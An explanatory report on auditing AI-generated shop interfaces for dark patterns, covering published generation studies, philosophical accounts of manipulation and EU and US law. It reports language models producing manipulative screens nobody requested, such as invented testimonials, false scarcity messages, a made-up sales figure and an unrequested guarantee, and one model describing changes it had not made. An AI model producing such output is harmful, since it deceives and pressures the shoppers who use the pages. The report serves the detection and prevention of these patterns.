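# Checking AI-generated interfaces and copy for manipulation before release

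## What is being checked, and at which points

AI-generated product output is interface code, screen flows and user-facing text that a language model produces for use in a product. Examples include a shop's checkout page, an app's sign-up form and the wording on its buttons. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write it from requests in ordinary language, and companies now show it to customers. Some of it contains manipulative design that nobody requested. A company can inspect all of it before release, and the question is how well the available inspection methods work.

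### From request to release

A screen usually begins with a business goal, such as selling more of one product. Someone turns the goal into a prompt, the written instruction to the model. The model returns code and text, and the person asks for changes over several rounds. A colleague may then review the result before the company releases it.

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, recorded most of that path. They asked 20 people with some programming knowledge to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop using the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The prompts had to be worded neutrally, which left the design decisions to the model. The researchers excluded any session in which the person named a design element such as a button, told the model to enlarge or highlight something, or used words like "force".

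One participant first asked ChatGPT for a product catalogue that included the shop's own sneaker, "The Schu". The resulting page was mostly harmless, apart from a banner that moved up and down to catch the eye. After two more requests, both aimed at making customers prefer the Schu, the page had nine manipulative features, including testimonials from invented customers, messages about low stock and high demand, a limited-time offer, and a comparison table that gave an exact price for the Schu but only a vague range for its competitors. ChatGPT described its work as "persuasive techniques, and interaction optimizations that focus attention and prompt action", and gave no warning about the effect on shoppers.

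The study ended there, but in a company the file would go on to review and then to customers. The review may not be thorough. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deception at Scale* that people who use models to build interfaces quickly often trust the output without checking it carefully.

### Dark patterns and the Gray ontology

The features on that shoe page are dark patterns. Dark patterns, also called "deceptive design", steer users against their own interests by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010 and set up darkpatterns.org to name and shame companies that used them. Until then, he wrote in List Apart's *Dark Patterns*, web designers had no term for the practice and never talked about it. Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010) reported his call for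 a code of ethics that good designers could show pushy bosses. This remedy suited the problem at the time, which was that managers wanted the tricks and designers had to build them.

Brignull's 2013 definition, which ACM (2023) reproduces beside later ones, also describes deliberate design. It refers to an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things they might not otherwise do". More recent definitions don't require this. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines a dark pattern as a design choice that impairs a user's ability to choose freely and with good information, whatever the designer intended, so the definition can cover a screen that no human designed.

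By then academics and regulators had published so many lists that the same trick went by several names. Gray and colleagues collected 262 entries from 11 sources and reduced them to 65 patterns on three levels. The top level has five broad strategies, the middle level describes angles of attack, and the lowest level describes specific devices on the screen. For example, "sneak into basket", which means adding an item to a shopper's cart without consent, is a lowest-level pattern. It belongs to "hiding information" on the middle level, which in turn belongs to the top-level strategy "sneaking". Researchers who study generated interfaces have largely settled on this classification, the Gray ontology, for their labels.

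Chen and colleagues asked four models for common parts of a web shop, such as a cart or a sign-in form, and their results include a screen for each of the five strategies. Interface interference means arranging a screen so that some actions stand out and others, or the facts behind them, are hard to find. In their example, a membership form collects a name and an email address with no explanation of what the shop will do with them. Forced action makes people do something extra before they can go on. In the example, a membership form with no close button appeared after the shopper put an item in the cart. Social engineering exploits people's biases and their wish to do what others do or expect. One generated cancellation screen emphasized the benefits the member would lose, which can make people hesitate.

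Sneaking hides or delays information that would have changed the user's mind. For example, one generated product list showed high ratings for two products but not the number of reviews behind them. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, as in a generated shopping cart with no way to remove an item or lower its quantity.

Few of these labels can be assigned from the picture alone. A membership form without a close button does no harm to someone who opened it to join. Chen and colleagues applied one of their obstruction labels, "no way back", only where the model had described the component as a window laid over the rest of the page, because otherwise the user could leave with the browser's back button. Interface interference also has unclear boundaries. Chen and colleagues included red and orange buttons in this category when the model had chosen the colours to create urgency,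 but many shop owners would call such a button ordinary marketing.

### Faults in the text

Copy, the text on a screen, has faults of its own because, unlike a button's size, it can be false. Most of these faults fall under social engineering. The faults differ in what a reviewer needs to catch them.

Invented reviews are the clearest case. Gray and colleagues count a testimonial as a dark pattern when its source is biased, misleading, incomplete or false, and a model that writes praise for a shop with no customers has no real customer experience to base it on. Whoever checks the page has to find out where each review came from. Checking for false scarcity also requires outside facts. "Only a few left" is useful information if stock really is low, so someone must look at the stock figures. False time pressure is easier to spot. A countdown that restarts when the page reloads is fake, and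 a limited-time message with no deadline meets the ontology's definition by its wording alone.

Unsupported claims are a broader category. In one conversation that Krauß and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT proposed the line "Over 10,000 units sold!" for a fictitious shop that had sold nothing, explaining that people often follow what others buy. Other pages had invented discounts. In another session, ChatGPT added a money-back guarantee, although the brief for the shop contained no refund policy. Such a guarantee isn't deceptive if the company honours it, but the company may not know about it until a customer mentions it.

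Guilt-inducing refusal buttons, which designers call confirmshaming, usually need no outside facts at all. The option to decline carries wording that makes the user feel foolish or mean for choosing it, something like "No thanks, I don't care about saving money". Milder versions are harder to judge. One cancellation screen in the Chen study warned members that their promotional price might not be available if they came back later. That may well be true, and a member might want to know it. (Teams that copy the ontology's labels should also know that Gray and colleagues place confirmshaming under "shaming" in their chart and under "personalization" in their appendix.)

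Omitting text can also mislead, as with the missing privacy notice and review counts above. Chen and colleagues point out that people find missing elements much harder to notice, because they must already have in mind what should be there.

### What changes when a model produces the screen

A code of ethics for designers assumes that designers know what they are building, but the person who ships a generated screen may have chosen none of its details. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting*, a research proposal for a 2026 workshop, Lin describes this problem in "vibe-coding", the practice of building software by telling a model in plain language what it should do. Lin argues that dark patterns in hand-made interfaces often came from a business strategy, whereas in vibe-coding they risk becoming a default that a novice passes on. The participants in the shoe-shop study fit that description fairly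 well. When the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished pages, only four of the 20 raised concerns.

The usual explanation for the default is training data. Krauß and colleagues argue that models reproduce what is common on the web, much as human designers copy a successful competitor. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a crawl of about 11,000 shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues, found dark patterns on at least 11.1 percent of them. It also found vendors who sold dark patterns ready-made. One had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it", and another advertised a plug-in that "will create fake orders of the selected products".

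This is plausible, but neither Krauß nor Chen examined what the models had trained on, and the mix of patterns does not match the web's very well. Social engineering made up 91 percent of the instances in the crawl but 14 percent in the components Chen and colleagues generated, where interface interference dominated. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, since a single component has much less room for testimonials than a whole page.

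Screens also now take much less effort to produce, so there are more of them to check, and checking is still laborious. Chen and colleagues generated 1,080 components for their first study, and people with a background in interaction design had to label every component by hand. They found at least one dark pattern in 55.8 percent of them. It is much less clear how many generated screens reach customers. Lin writes of novices deploying products "at scale" but gives no figures.

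### Five places for a check

A team can check the prompt first, before any screen exists. The goal it sets matters because instructions such as "Maximize conversion rate" (the share of visitors who buy) made dark patterns more common in the Chen experiment. At this stage, the team can also add a prohibited-pattern specification, a written list of designs the model must not produce.

A model can also explain its output after producing it. Chen and colleagues required the model to give a design rationale with every component, stating why the component looks as it does, when it appears and what users can do with it. The rationales included details that a screenshot could not show, such as that one sign-up form was to appear "after adding items to cart for non-members". A rationale may not give the real cause of the design, but it puts the intended behaviour in writing, and a reviewer can act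 on that.

A human reviewer can compare the copy with the stock list and ask a colleague whether the discount is real. But people disagree about what counts as manipulation. The four annotators in the Chen study disagreed so often at first that they stopped to write a handbook with clearer criteria.

A detector is software that flags possible dark patterns in code, screenshots or recorded flows. Lin proposes one that would measure text contrast, compare the sizes of "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, and search the copy for phrases such as "offer expires". People would then examine whatever it flagged. A detector can check far more screens than a reviewer can, but it cannot identify an invented testimonial without the shop's records.

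The last check is an effect test, which measures what users understand and choose when they are shown the design. It is the only one of the five checks that can establish that a design actually misleads anyone. A team can run the test before release with recruited participants, but this takes time and a screen finished enough to use.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have studied these checks in several ways, which don't all support the same kind of conclusion. Chen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 15 components and four models, testing each combination six times under each of three conditions: business goals in the instructions, usability goals, or neither. Because only the goals differed, they can conclude that the business goals caused the increase in dark patterns. That conclusion applies to the prompts and models they tested, and the developers have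 since replaced all four models. The experiment is weaker evidence about a company where staff rewrite prompts and discard the worst drafts.

A benchmark test scores a system against a fixed collection of items with known answers, which lets a buyer compare two detectors on equal terms. The score can be no more accurate than the labels, and it depends on the marking scheme. Lin's proposed index for ranking generation tools would give five points for adding an item to a user's cart without asking and one point for a shaming button, so a tool that produced five shaming buttons would tie with one that added a single unrequested item. If half the items in the collection contain dark patterns, a good score is a poor guide to how many false alarms a team would face on screens that are mostly clean.

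Field observation, such as the 2019 crawl, records the practices found in real products. It is the best source on how common a practice is, though its figures are usually minimums because a crawler misses what it cannot recognise. It is weak on causes because a finished web page seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote it, or what the company wanted.

Case records are court judgments, settlements, regulators' decisions and companies' own accounts of what went wrong. Gray and colleagues cite the $245 million judgment against Epic Games over manipulative purchase design in its game Fortnite. Such a record can be very detailed about one company, sometimes including internal messages about why it kept a design. Case records cannot show how common manipulative design is, because a case exists only if somebody noticed the problem and pursued it. They are also of limited use to a reviewer,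 because Gray and colleagues found that decisions often describe an infringement in general terms without naming the specific pattern on the screen.

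## Theory and law: what counts as manipulation, and whether intent matters

A reviewer needs a reason to reject a screen as manipulative, and philosophers, computer scientists and legislators have offered several. To compare them, suppose a member of an online shop clicks "Cancel membership" and sees a page, written by a language model, that lists what they will lose: free delivery, member prices and 1,200 reward points. Everything on the list is true. The page has two buttons of equal size below the list, "Keep my membership" and "Continue to cancel". Chen and colleagues labelled a similar generated screen social engineering, though a shop could reasonably call it a reminder.

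### Accounts of manipulation

In *The Ethics of Manipulation*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle sorts the main accounts of manipulation into three groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. The cancellation page mostly passes this test because it gives the member facts to think about, but the list may work partly because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

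Others see manipulation as trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a mistaken sense of what matters. The page would fail this test if the 1,200 points were worth $1.20 but the layout made them look like the main thing at stake. The remaining account is that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, such as nagging or inducing guilt. A single list before the exit is mild pressure, but three such pages in a row would be hard to defend.

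These accounts assume a human manipulator. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked how the idea could apply to software whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They found that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so improves its results on whatever its training or operation rewards. The shop earns another fee when a member stays, but the model that wrote the page has an incentive to keep members only if someone feeds the retention figures back into its training or instructions.

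Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if it acts as if it were pursuing a change in the user, whether or not it has a mind. One way to check is to ask whether the shop would keep the list of what members lose by leaving even if the list never stopped anyone from leaving. If it would, perhaps because members complain about losing points without warning, the list is there to inform them; otherwise, it is there to retain them.

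Covertness is how unaware people are of the attempt to influence them. Every member can see the list, but few would know if the shop had tried ten versions of it and kept the one that led to the fewest cancellations. Harm varies by member. The reminder benefits someone who had forgotten about the points, but a member who never uses the membership and stays because of the page loses money every month.

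Carroll and colleagues propose that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition doesn't require harm, which fits ordinary usage, since people can be manipulated for their own good. Under this definition, the cancellation page is a borderline case, because its attempt to influence the member is largely in plain view. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had reliable tools for measuring this kind of manipulation.

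Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) started from designs that people already called dark patterns and asked what was wrong with them. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, they reviewed the research and found no single concern behind it. They describe four grounds for objecting to a design, and each would lead a team to look for something different on the cancellation page:

- **Individual welfare:** whether members pay for months they don't want, or spend time and effort getting out.
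- **Collective welfare:** whether the page weakens competition, because a cheaper rival gains fewer customers if people find it hard to leave their current shop.
- **Regulatory objectives:** whether the page defeats the purpose of a law, such as a rule that leaving must be as easy as joining.
- **Individual autonomy:** whether members end up with the choice they would have made for their own reasons.

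The four can lead to different conclusions. A page might save most members money and still interfere with their autonomy. But a reviewer can object on any of these grounds without knowing what the designer intended.

### Judging by intent or by effect

Every screen influences the people who use it, if only because one button has to come first, so effects alone are a poor guide to manipulation. A shop whose clumsy menu design hides the cancellation link may lose as few members as a shop that buries the link on purpose, yet most people would say only the second shop manipulated anyone. Intent also helps predict what a company will do next. If both shops are told to move the link, the first will probably move it, and the second will look for a new obstacle. It also seems unfair to blame people for an effect they neither wanted nor could have foreseen.

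On the other hand, a member who pays for three extra months loses the same amount whether a manager planned the page or a model copied the idea from the web. Intent is difficult to prove even when there is a designer to question, and a generated screen may not have one. A rule based only on intent would also reward companies for not checking, because staff could write a vague prompt, accept whatever came back and truthfully say that they had not intended to manipulate anyone. A team can, however, measure the page's effect on users before release.

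Judging by effect is also difficult because the result depends on the comparison. The list may reduce cancellations compared with a page that has no list, but not compared with a page that shows both the lost benefits and the money saved. Someone has to decide which page is the fair baseline, since that can't be measured.

Likely effect is a better standard than intent for deciding whether to release an interface, because a team can fix a misleading screen without knowing how it came about. Before release, intent is mainly useful as a clue. For example, a prompt that asks for copy to "make people hesitate" gives the reviewer a good reason to test the result. Intent matters more after release, when someone has to decide who is to blame.

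### Whose intent

Anyone who judges manipulation by intent has to say whose intent counts. For an AI-generated screen, there are at least four candidates: the company, the person who wrote the prompt, the model, and the process that selects which version to keep.

A company's intent shows in its targets, its instructions and its decisions to keep a design after learning how it affects users. The US case over Amazon Prime's cancellation process relied partly on internal records of this sort. A retention target alone proves little, though, because a company can also keep members by improving its service.

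The person writing the prompt may have had an innocent aim. Participants in the shoe-shop study were trying to promote a sneaker and did not ask for invented testimonials. If they did anything wrong, it was accepting the page without objecting, which is closer to carelessness than to manipulation.

Whether the model intended anything is disputed, but researchers already use its stated purposes as evidence. Chen and colleagues judged red and orange buttons by the model's stated reason for choosing the colour, so two identical buttons could receive different labels. The "as if" standard in the Carroll paper permits this without any claim about the model's internal workings. The standard doesn't help assign blame, however, because a court can't fine a model.

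The selection process is the strangest candidate. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the cancellation page, two of them misleading, and the shop shows each version to some of its members. If misleading wording keeps more members, the test will probably pick one of those two. The process favours deception whenever deception works, even though the model had no stake in the result and the staff may never have read the winning version closely.

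Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulators want their influence to succeed and don't care whether it shows people good reasons for what they do. A test that counts only cancellations likewise ignores whether users see good reasons, and the company is responsible for this because its staff chose what to count.

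### What the existing laws require

Most laws on manipulation don't require intent, so they avoid the question of whose intent matters. The main exception is the word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques.

| Rule | What it prohibits | Is intent required? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair free and informed decisions | No; recital 67 covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect" | Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, except micro and small firms |
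| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Partly; the "objective, or the effect" of distortion is enough, but "purposefully" qualifies the techniques | Companies that put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it |
| California privacy regulations, section 7004 | Interfaces that substantially subvert or impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice | No, but intent is a factor | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy law, when they take privacy requests or ask for consent |
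| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), deception standard | Claims, omissions or practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision | No | Most businesses that sell to US consumers; banks are among the exceptions |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't apply to most consumer cancellation pages, although Article 25(3) mentions making a service harder to leave than to join as a practice on which the European Commission may issue guidance. Article 25 covers only online platforms, and a shop that sells only its own goods isn't one. Article 25(2) also excludes practices that fall under EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers. Most of these pages fall under that directive.

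The AI Act's ban is harder to apply to product screens than its wording suggests. It requires significant harm, and an unwanted month of membership would rarely qualify. Under Recital 29, the company need not have intended the harm. The article also leaves unclear what counts as use of an AI system. Using a model to chat with a member who is trying to leave clearly counts. A page that a model wrote last month may not, because it is ordinary code by the time a member sees it.

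California's regulations deal most directly with companies that don't check their interfaces for manipulation. In the version that took effect in March 2023, a business's intent is "not determinative". An interface that impairs choice by accident may still be a dark pattern if the business knows about the effect and doesn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business, so the rules cover a team that accepts generated screens and never tests them.

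The same regulations require symmetry of choice, meaning the more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. A reviewer can check this by counting steps. However, these rules would apply to the cancellation page only if it also asked for something like permission to keep using the member's data.

The FTC's standard, set out in a 1983 policy statement, has the widest reach of the four in ordinary commerce. Under this standard, a page can mislead without containing a false sentence. If a member has paid until the end of June, "You will lose free delivery" could mean today or on 30 June. If reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. Evidence that the seller meant to make an implied claim can make the FTC's case easier, because the agency will then infer that the claim mattered to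 consumers.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon close the gap that Article 25 leaves. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and apply directly in every member state. According to its explanatory memorandum, the regulation would keep the substance of the directive and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and influencer marketing, among other things.

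Article 10(1) would ban interfaces that traders design, organise or operate "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording is close to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), including traders outside the EU that target consumers there (Legal 500, *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons*, 2026). It would therefore cover the shop with the cancellation page.

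The word "likely" makes this a test of probable effect. The Italian technology site melamorsicata.it, in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), argues that the definition of a dark pattern bases the judgement on the designer's intention instead of the outcome, but Article 10(1) does not mention intention.

The proposal also contains a blacklist of practices that would be unfair in all cases. The law firm Jones Day counts 52 of them, including ten dark patterns, in *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also reported ten banned designs, two days before the proposal was published. A company that checked its screens only against those ten would miss rules elsewhere in the list. For example, the list would ban limited-time offers that don't disclose how long they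 last, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

A regulator would not have to show that a blacklisted dark pattern was liable to influence anyone. The list thus avoids the argument between intent and effect by judging the design itself. Several of the entries that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer names could apply to a cancellation page:

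- presenting the choice not to buy as the wrong one
- persistently asking people to reconsider a decision
- using confusing language, such as double negatives, to present a choice
- making it disproportionately difficult to refuse, withdraw or change a choice

A single page with a true list and a clear exit probably avoids all of these. A second page asking "Are you sure?" comes closer to persistent asking, and it isn't clear how many requests are too many.

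Lawyers already differ over how far the ban on shaming would go. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives "We're sad to see you go" as an example of shaming that the list would prohibit. That seems stricter than Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's description, since a shop can express regret without suggesting that the member is making a mistake. A cautious team would remove the line, since it gives the member no useful information.

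The page could also break a different rule even if nothing on it is misleading. Legal 500 reports that ending a contract would have to be no more burdensome than signing up. If joining took one screen and leaving takes two because of the list, the extra screen might be a violation whatever it contains.

Press reports of fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover are accurate for the largest cases. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* links the figure to new powers for the Commission to investigate companies directly, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog places it in Article 35(6). Those powers depend on a companion proposal on enforcement. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* explains that they would cover companies larger than small and medium-sized enterprises, and only infringements that harm or are likely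 to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population.

National authorities would handle other cases, and a small shop with a bad cancellation page would not face the 6 percent fine. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable.

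Article 34 may matter more to teams that ship generated screens. Legal 500 reports that a court or regulator could require a business to provide evidence of how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers, and that failing to provide it could count against the business. A company that kept no record of why its model produced a page and never tested the page's effects would have little evidence to provide.

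None of this is law yet. Kennedy van der Laan, in *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), noted on 4 December that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments can both change it during that procedure. Jones Day found no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for redesigning so many interfaces.

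The Commission would also be able to add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital design.

### Where persuasion stops

Existing EU laws give little guidance on ordinary marketing. Recitals to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act protect legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, provided they comply with the law. This is circular for anyone trying to find out whether a practice is legitimate.

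The melamorsicata.it article has no legal authority, but its distinction is more practical. It counts recommending a plan, reminding people of a real deadline and shortening the path to what they came for as persuasion. A design becomes a dark pattern when the company profits from consent that people would not have given if well informed and free of pressure. To apply this to the cancellation page, suppose the points are worth $12 and another year of membership costs $96. If members who see both figures stay as often as members who see only the list, the list is probably persuading them honestly. If many more of those who see the figures leave, the original page depended on omitting them.

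The general legal test in the proposed act is similar but less strict. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a practice would generally be unfair if it falls below the standard of care expected of an honest trader and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. A page that confuses one person in ten might pass. The test would be stricter if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that a vulnerable group was most likely to be affected.

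Some versions of the cancellation page remain undecided under all of these tests, such as one that is true but one-sided. Leaving out material information is misleading under the proposed act, but members already know the price they pay, and it is unclear whether a shop has to repeat it when they decide to leave.

Personalised lists are harder still to judge. If a model picks the three benefits a member has used most, the page becomes more relevant to that member and more effective at keeping them. The member may not realise that other people see a different list. Carroll and colleagues would treat this hidden selection as a sign of manipulation. Under the FTC's standard, the list would probably not be deceptive if every item was true and nothing important was missing.

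The tests are also hard to apply to wording that a company keeps only because it works. Suppose the winning version of the page is accurate and no longer or more prominent than the others, but it reduces cancellations by a fifth and nobody at the shop can explain why. Members may have found a good reason to stay, or the wording may exploit a weakness that nobody has identified. The cancellation figures would look the same either way, so the shop would have to ask members what they understood and whether they were still content with their choice a month later.

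## Audits of what models produce when nobody asks for manipulation

A generation audit prompts models many times under set conditions and counts the dark patterns in what they produce. Two such audits have covered shop interfaces: the shoe-shop study by Krauß and colleagues and the component experiment by Chen and colleagues. Both teams found dark patterns in much of the output. The amount depends on the goal in the prompt and on what the researchers agreed to call a dark pattern.

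### Three rounds with ChatGPT

Krauß and colleagues gave each participant one of two jobs. Ten people built a product catalogue that showed the shop's own sneaker beside other brands, and ten built a checkout that included a newsletter sign-up. In the first round, participants asked ChatGPT only for the page. In the second and third, they asked it, in their own words, to make customers more likely to prefer the sneaker or sign up for the newsletter. They could not edit the code by hand, so ChatGPT produced everything on the page. The researchers collected 50 sessions and kept 20, after removing incomplete or unusable submissions and those in which the participant had dictated the design.

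Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern, and five of those six were catalogues. All 20 final versions contained at least one, with a mean of five and a maximum of nine. The final catalogues averaged six and the final checkouts three.

Discounts were the most common pattern in the final pages, with 18 instances, followed by visual prominence (making the shop's preferred option stand out), with 17. Testimonials and limited-time messages appeared 11 times each. Cruder tricks were rarer, with two countdown timers, two shaming messages and four newsletter sign-ups that ChatGPT had ticked in advance or tucked into the checkout.

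"Neutral" here describes how participants worded their design requests, not what they wanted from the page. In one accepted prompt, a participant asked ChatGPT to make people "more tempted to sign up". In another, a participant complained that sales were still below expectations and asked for a page that made customers even more likely to buy the sneaker. A human designer might well take either as a hint to push harder. The prompts are realistic, since managers do talk this way. But the final pages show what ChatGPT did under repeated commercial pressure, and the first versions are better evidence of what it did without any.

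The study also cannot separate the effect of the commercial goal from that of repeated requests. No participant used the later rounds to ask for something harmless, such as clearer navigation, so the results don't rule out that ChatGPT adds persuasive extras whenever someone asks for an improvement. Because the researchers labelled only the first and third versions, it is unclear whether a single commercial request would have been enough to produce these extras.

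Some of the labels are debatable too. About 30 of the roughly 100 instances in the final pages belong to four pattern types that Krauß and colleagues added to the Gray ontology and describe as "arguable". Two of these types are discounts and placing the shop's own product first. Almost every shop puts the product it most wants to sell in the best position. A discount deceives people only if the shop doesn't honour it or made up the earlier price, and a fictitious shop has no price history to check.

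The testimonials raise a similar problem. In one session, ChatGPT told the participant to change the review text to reflect real customer feedback "if available". A developer who overlooks that advice publishes invented reviews. The audit measured the pages as ChatGPT delivered them, which may be worse than what a careful company would release.

As a small cross-check, the researchers replayed the prompts from five ChatGPT sessions on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ChatGPT had produced many dark patterns in three of those sessions and few in the other two. Gemini's final pages had between zero and two dark patterns each, and Claude's had between two and six. The totals across the five sessions were 5 for Gemini, 22 for Claude and 30 for ChatGPT.

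Those totals are a poor basis for choosing a model. The researchers picked three of the sessions because ChatGPT's counts in them were high, so another model would probably have scored lower on them even if it was no better overall. Gemini also sometimes described changes without making them. Its written advice included pop-ups that appear when a visitor tries to leave, so a developer who followed it would have ended up with a worse page than the one the researchers scored. The cross-check does show that the problem was not limited to ChatGPT.

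### Fifteen parts of a web shop

Chen and colleagues used no human participants and asked models for each of 15 component types in a single standard sentence. They drew the types from an industry review of 279 leading shopping sites. In the business condition, the models also received nine rules based on common sales targets, such as "Maximize average order size". The usability condition had seven rules on matters such as clear feedback and consistency, and the baseline had none.

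Overall, 55.8 percent of components contained at least one dark pattern, and 30.6 percent contained two or more. The overall rate varied most with the type of component, but also with the goal and the model.

| Group | Components | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal in the prompt** | | |
| None (baseline) | 360 | 52.5% |
| Business | 360 | 68.3% |
| Usability | 360 | 46.7% |
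| **Model** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 270 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 270 | 55.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 270 | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 270 | 60.7% |
| **Component (highest and lowest)** | | |
| Banner with current deals | 72 | 100% |
| Membership sign-up | 72 | 95.8% |
| Membership cancellation | 72 | 81.9% |
| Account creation | 72 | 81.9% |
| Order tracking | 72 | 6.9% |
| Search panel | 72 | 5.6% |

Business goals raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points over the baseline. With 360 components in each condition and a standard margin of error, the true increase is likely between about 9 and 23 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

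The usability result is less clear because the 5.8-point fall in the rate was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of one or two, so usability goals may help somewhat, but the experiment was too small to tell. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can satisfy such goals in ways that still steer people. For instance, several sales banners used vivid colour gradients in the name of "high visibility and high contrast".

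Differences between the models were modest. DeepSeek-V3 produced significantly fewer components with dark patterns than Grok 3 Beta or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its difference from GPT-4.1 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other three models did not differ significantly from one another. Chen and colleagues note that the two models with the highest rates were built for step-by-step reasoning, and suggest that reasoning might make a model better at manipulation. Four models are too few to support that, particularly as GPT-4.1 was not clearly different from either reasoning model.

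The type of component affected the rate far more than the choice of model did. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 14 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while the rates for deal banners and search panels differed by 94 points. A team with limited review time would do better to concentrate on banners, sign-up forms and cancellation screens than on choosing a model.

The 100 percent figure for banners may partly reflect the task. Banners are meant to promote something, and the researchers asked for one with "current deals" without supplying any. They also told the models to avoid placeholder text and to make every component closely resemble a real shop. The models therefore had to invent offers and imitate a kind of website on which dark patterns are common. A company that supplies its real offers and lets the model use placeholders might get banners with fewer dark patterns, but neither audit tested this.

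### "No way back"

The annotators also found a pattern missing from the Gray ontology. They named it "no way back" and defined it as a design that stops people from undoing a step or returning to where they were. It appeared in 31 components: 12 account-creation forms, 8 sign-in forms, 8 shopping carts and 3 membership forms.

The task's design may partly explain the missing close and remove buttons. The researchers allowed only HTML and CSS, which define a page's structure and appearance, and excluded JavaScript, which makes a page respond to what people do. A button that removes an item from a cart normally needs JavaScript, so a model might leave it out because it wouldn't work. A reviewer should still reject a cart that doesn't let people remove items.

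The label also relies on the model's own description of the component as a window over the page, which may be inaccurate. *Design Theater* (2026) compared the explanations and output of five interface-generating tools across 24 design tasks and 120 interfaces. It found widespread mismatches, concentrated in how the interfaces functioned. If the models in the audit were similar, some of the windows that supposedly trapped users may have been ordinary sections of a page.

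### What a stricter count would leave

Chen and colleagues counted 1,061 dark patterns, about a third of which fell under two labels. They labelled 226 as using colour to prompt action and 114 as missing information. Most of the 114 were forms that asked for an email address without a privacy notice.

Both are open to challenge. The colour labels are based on the model's stated reasons, and few users would say that a green "Create account" button had deceived them. A missing privacy notice is more serious, and Chen and colleagues say that shopping sites are required to have one. But the annotators saw only the form, and on a real site the notice might be in the footer or on the next screen.

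Based on the published totals, at least 34.9 percent of components would still contain a dark pattern after removing the colour labels alone. After removing both kinds of disputed label, the rate would be between 27.5 and 55.8 percent. The range is wide because the totals don't show how often a disputed label was the only one on a component. Even at the lowest figure, more than a quarter of the components had some other fault, such as a form that people could not dismiss or a rating that didn't give the number of reviews.

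A stricter count might also weaken the effect of business goals. Components made under those goals contained 210 more dark patterns than the baseline components. Of these, 175 were interface interference, the strategy that includes colour and missing information, and only 31 were social engineering. The jump to 68.3 percent is less alarming if bright buttons are considered ordinary marketing, although interface interference also includes making one option much more prominent than another, which is harder to excuse.

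Other features of the study lowered the count. The components had no JavaScript, so they could not include working countdowns, repeated pop-ups or messages triggered when someone moves to leave the page. ChatGPT produced all of these in the shoe-shop study, where the pages included JavaScript. Isolated components cannot show a fault that spans several screens, such as a fee that first appears at the last step of checkout. The researchers also kept a label only if at least two annotators had applied it to the same component.

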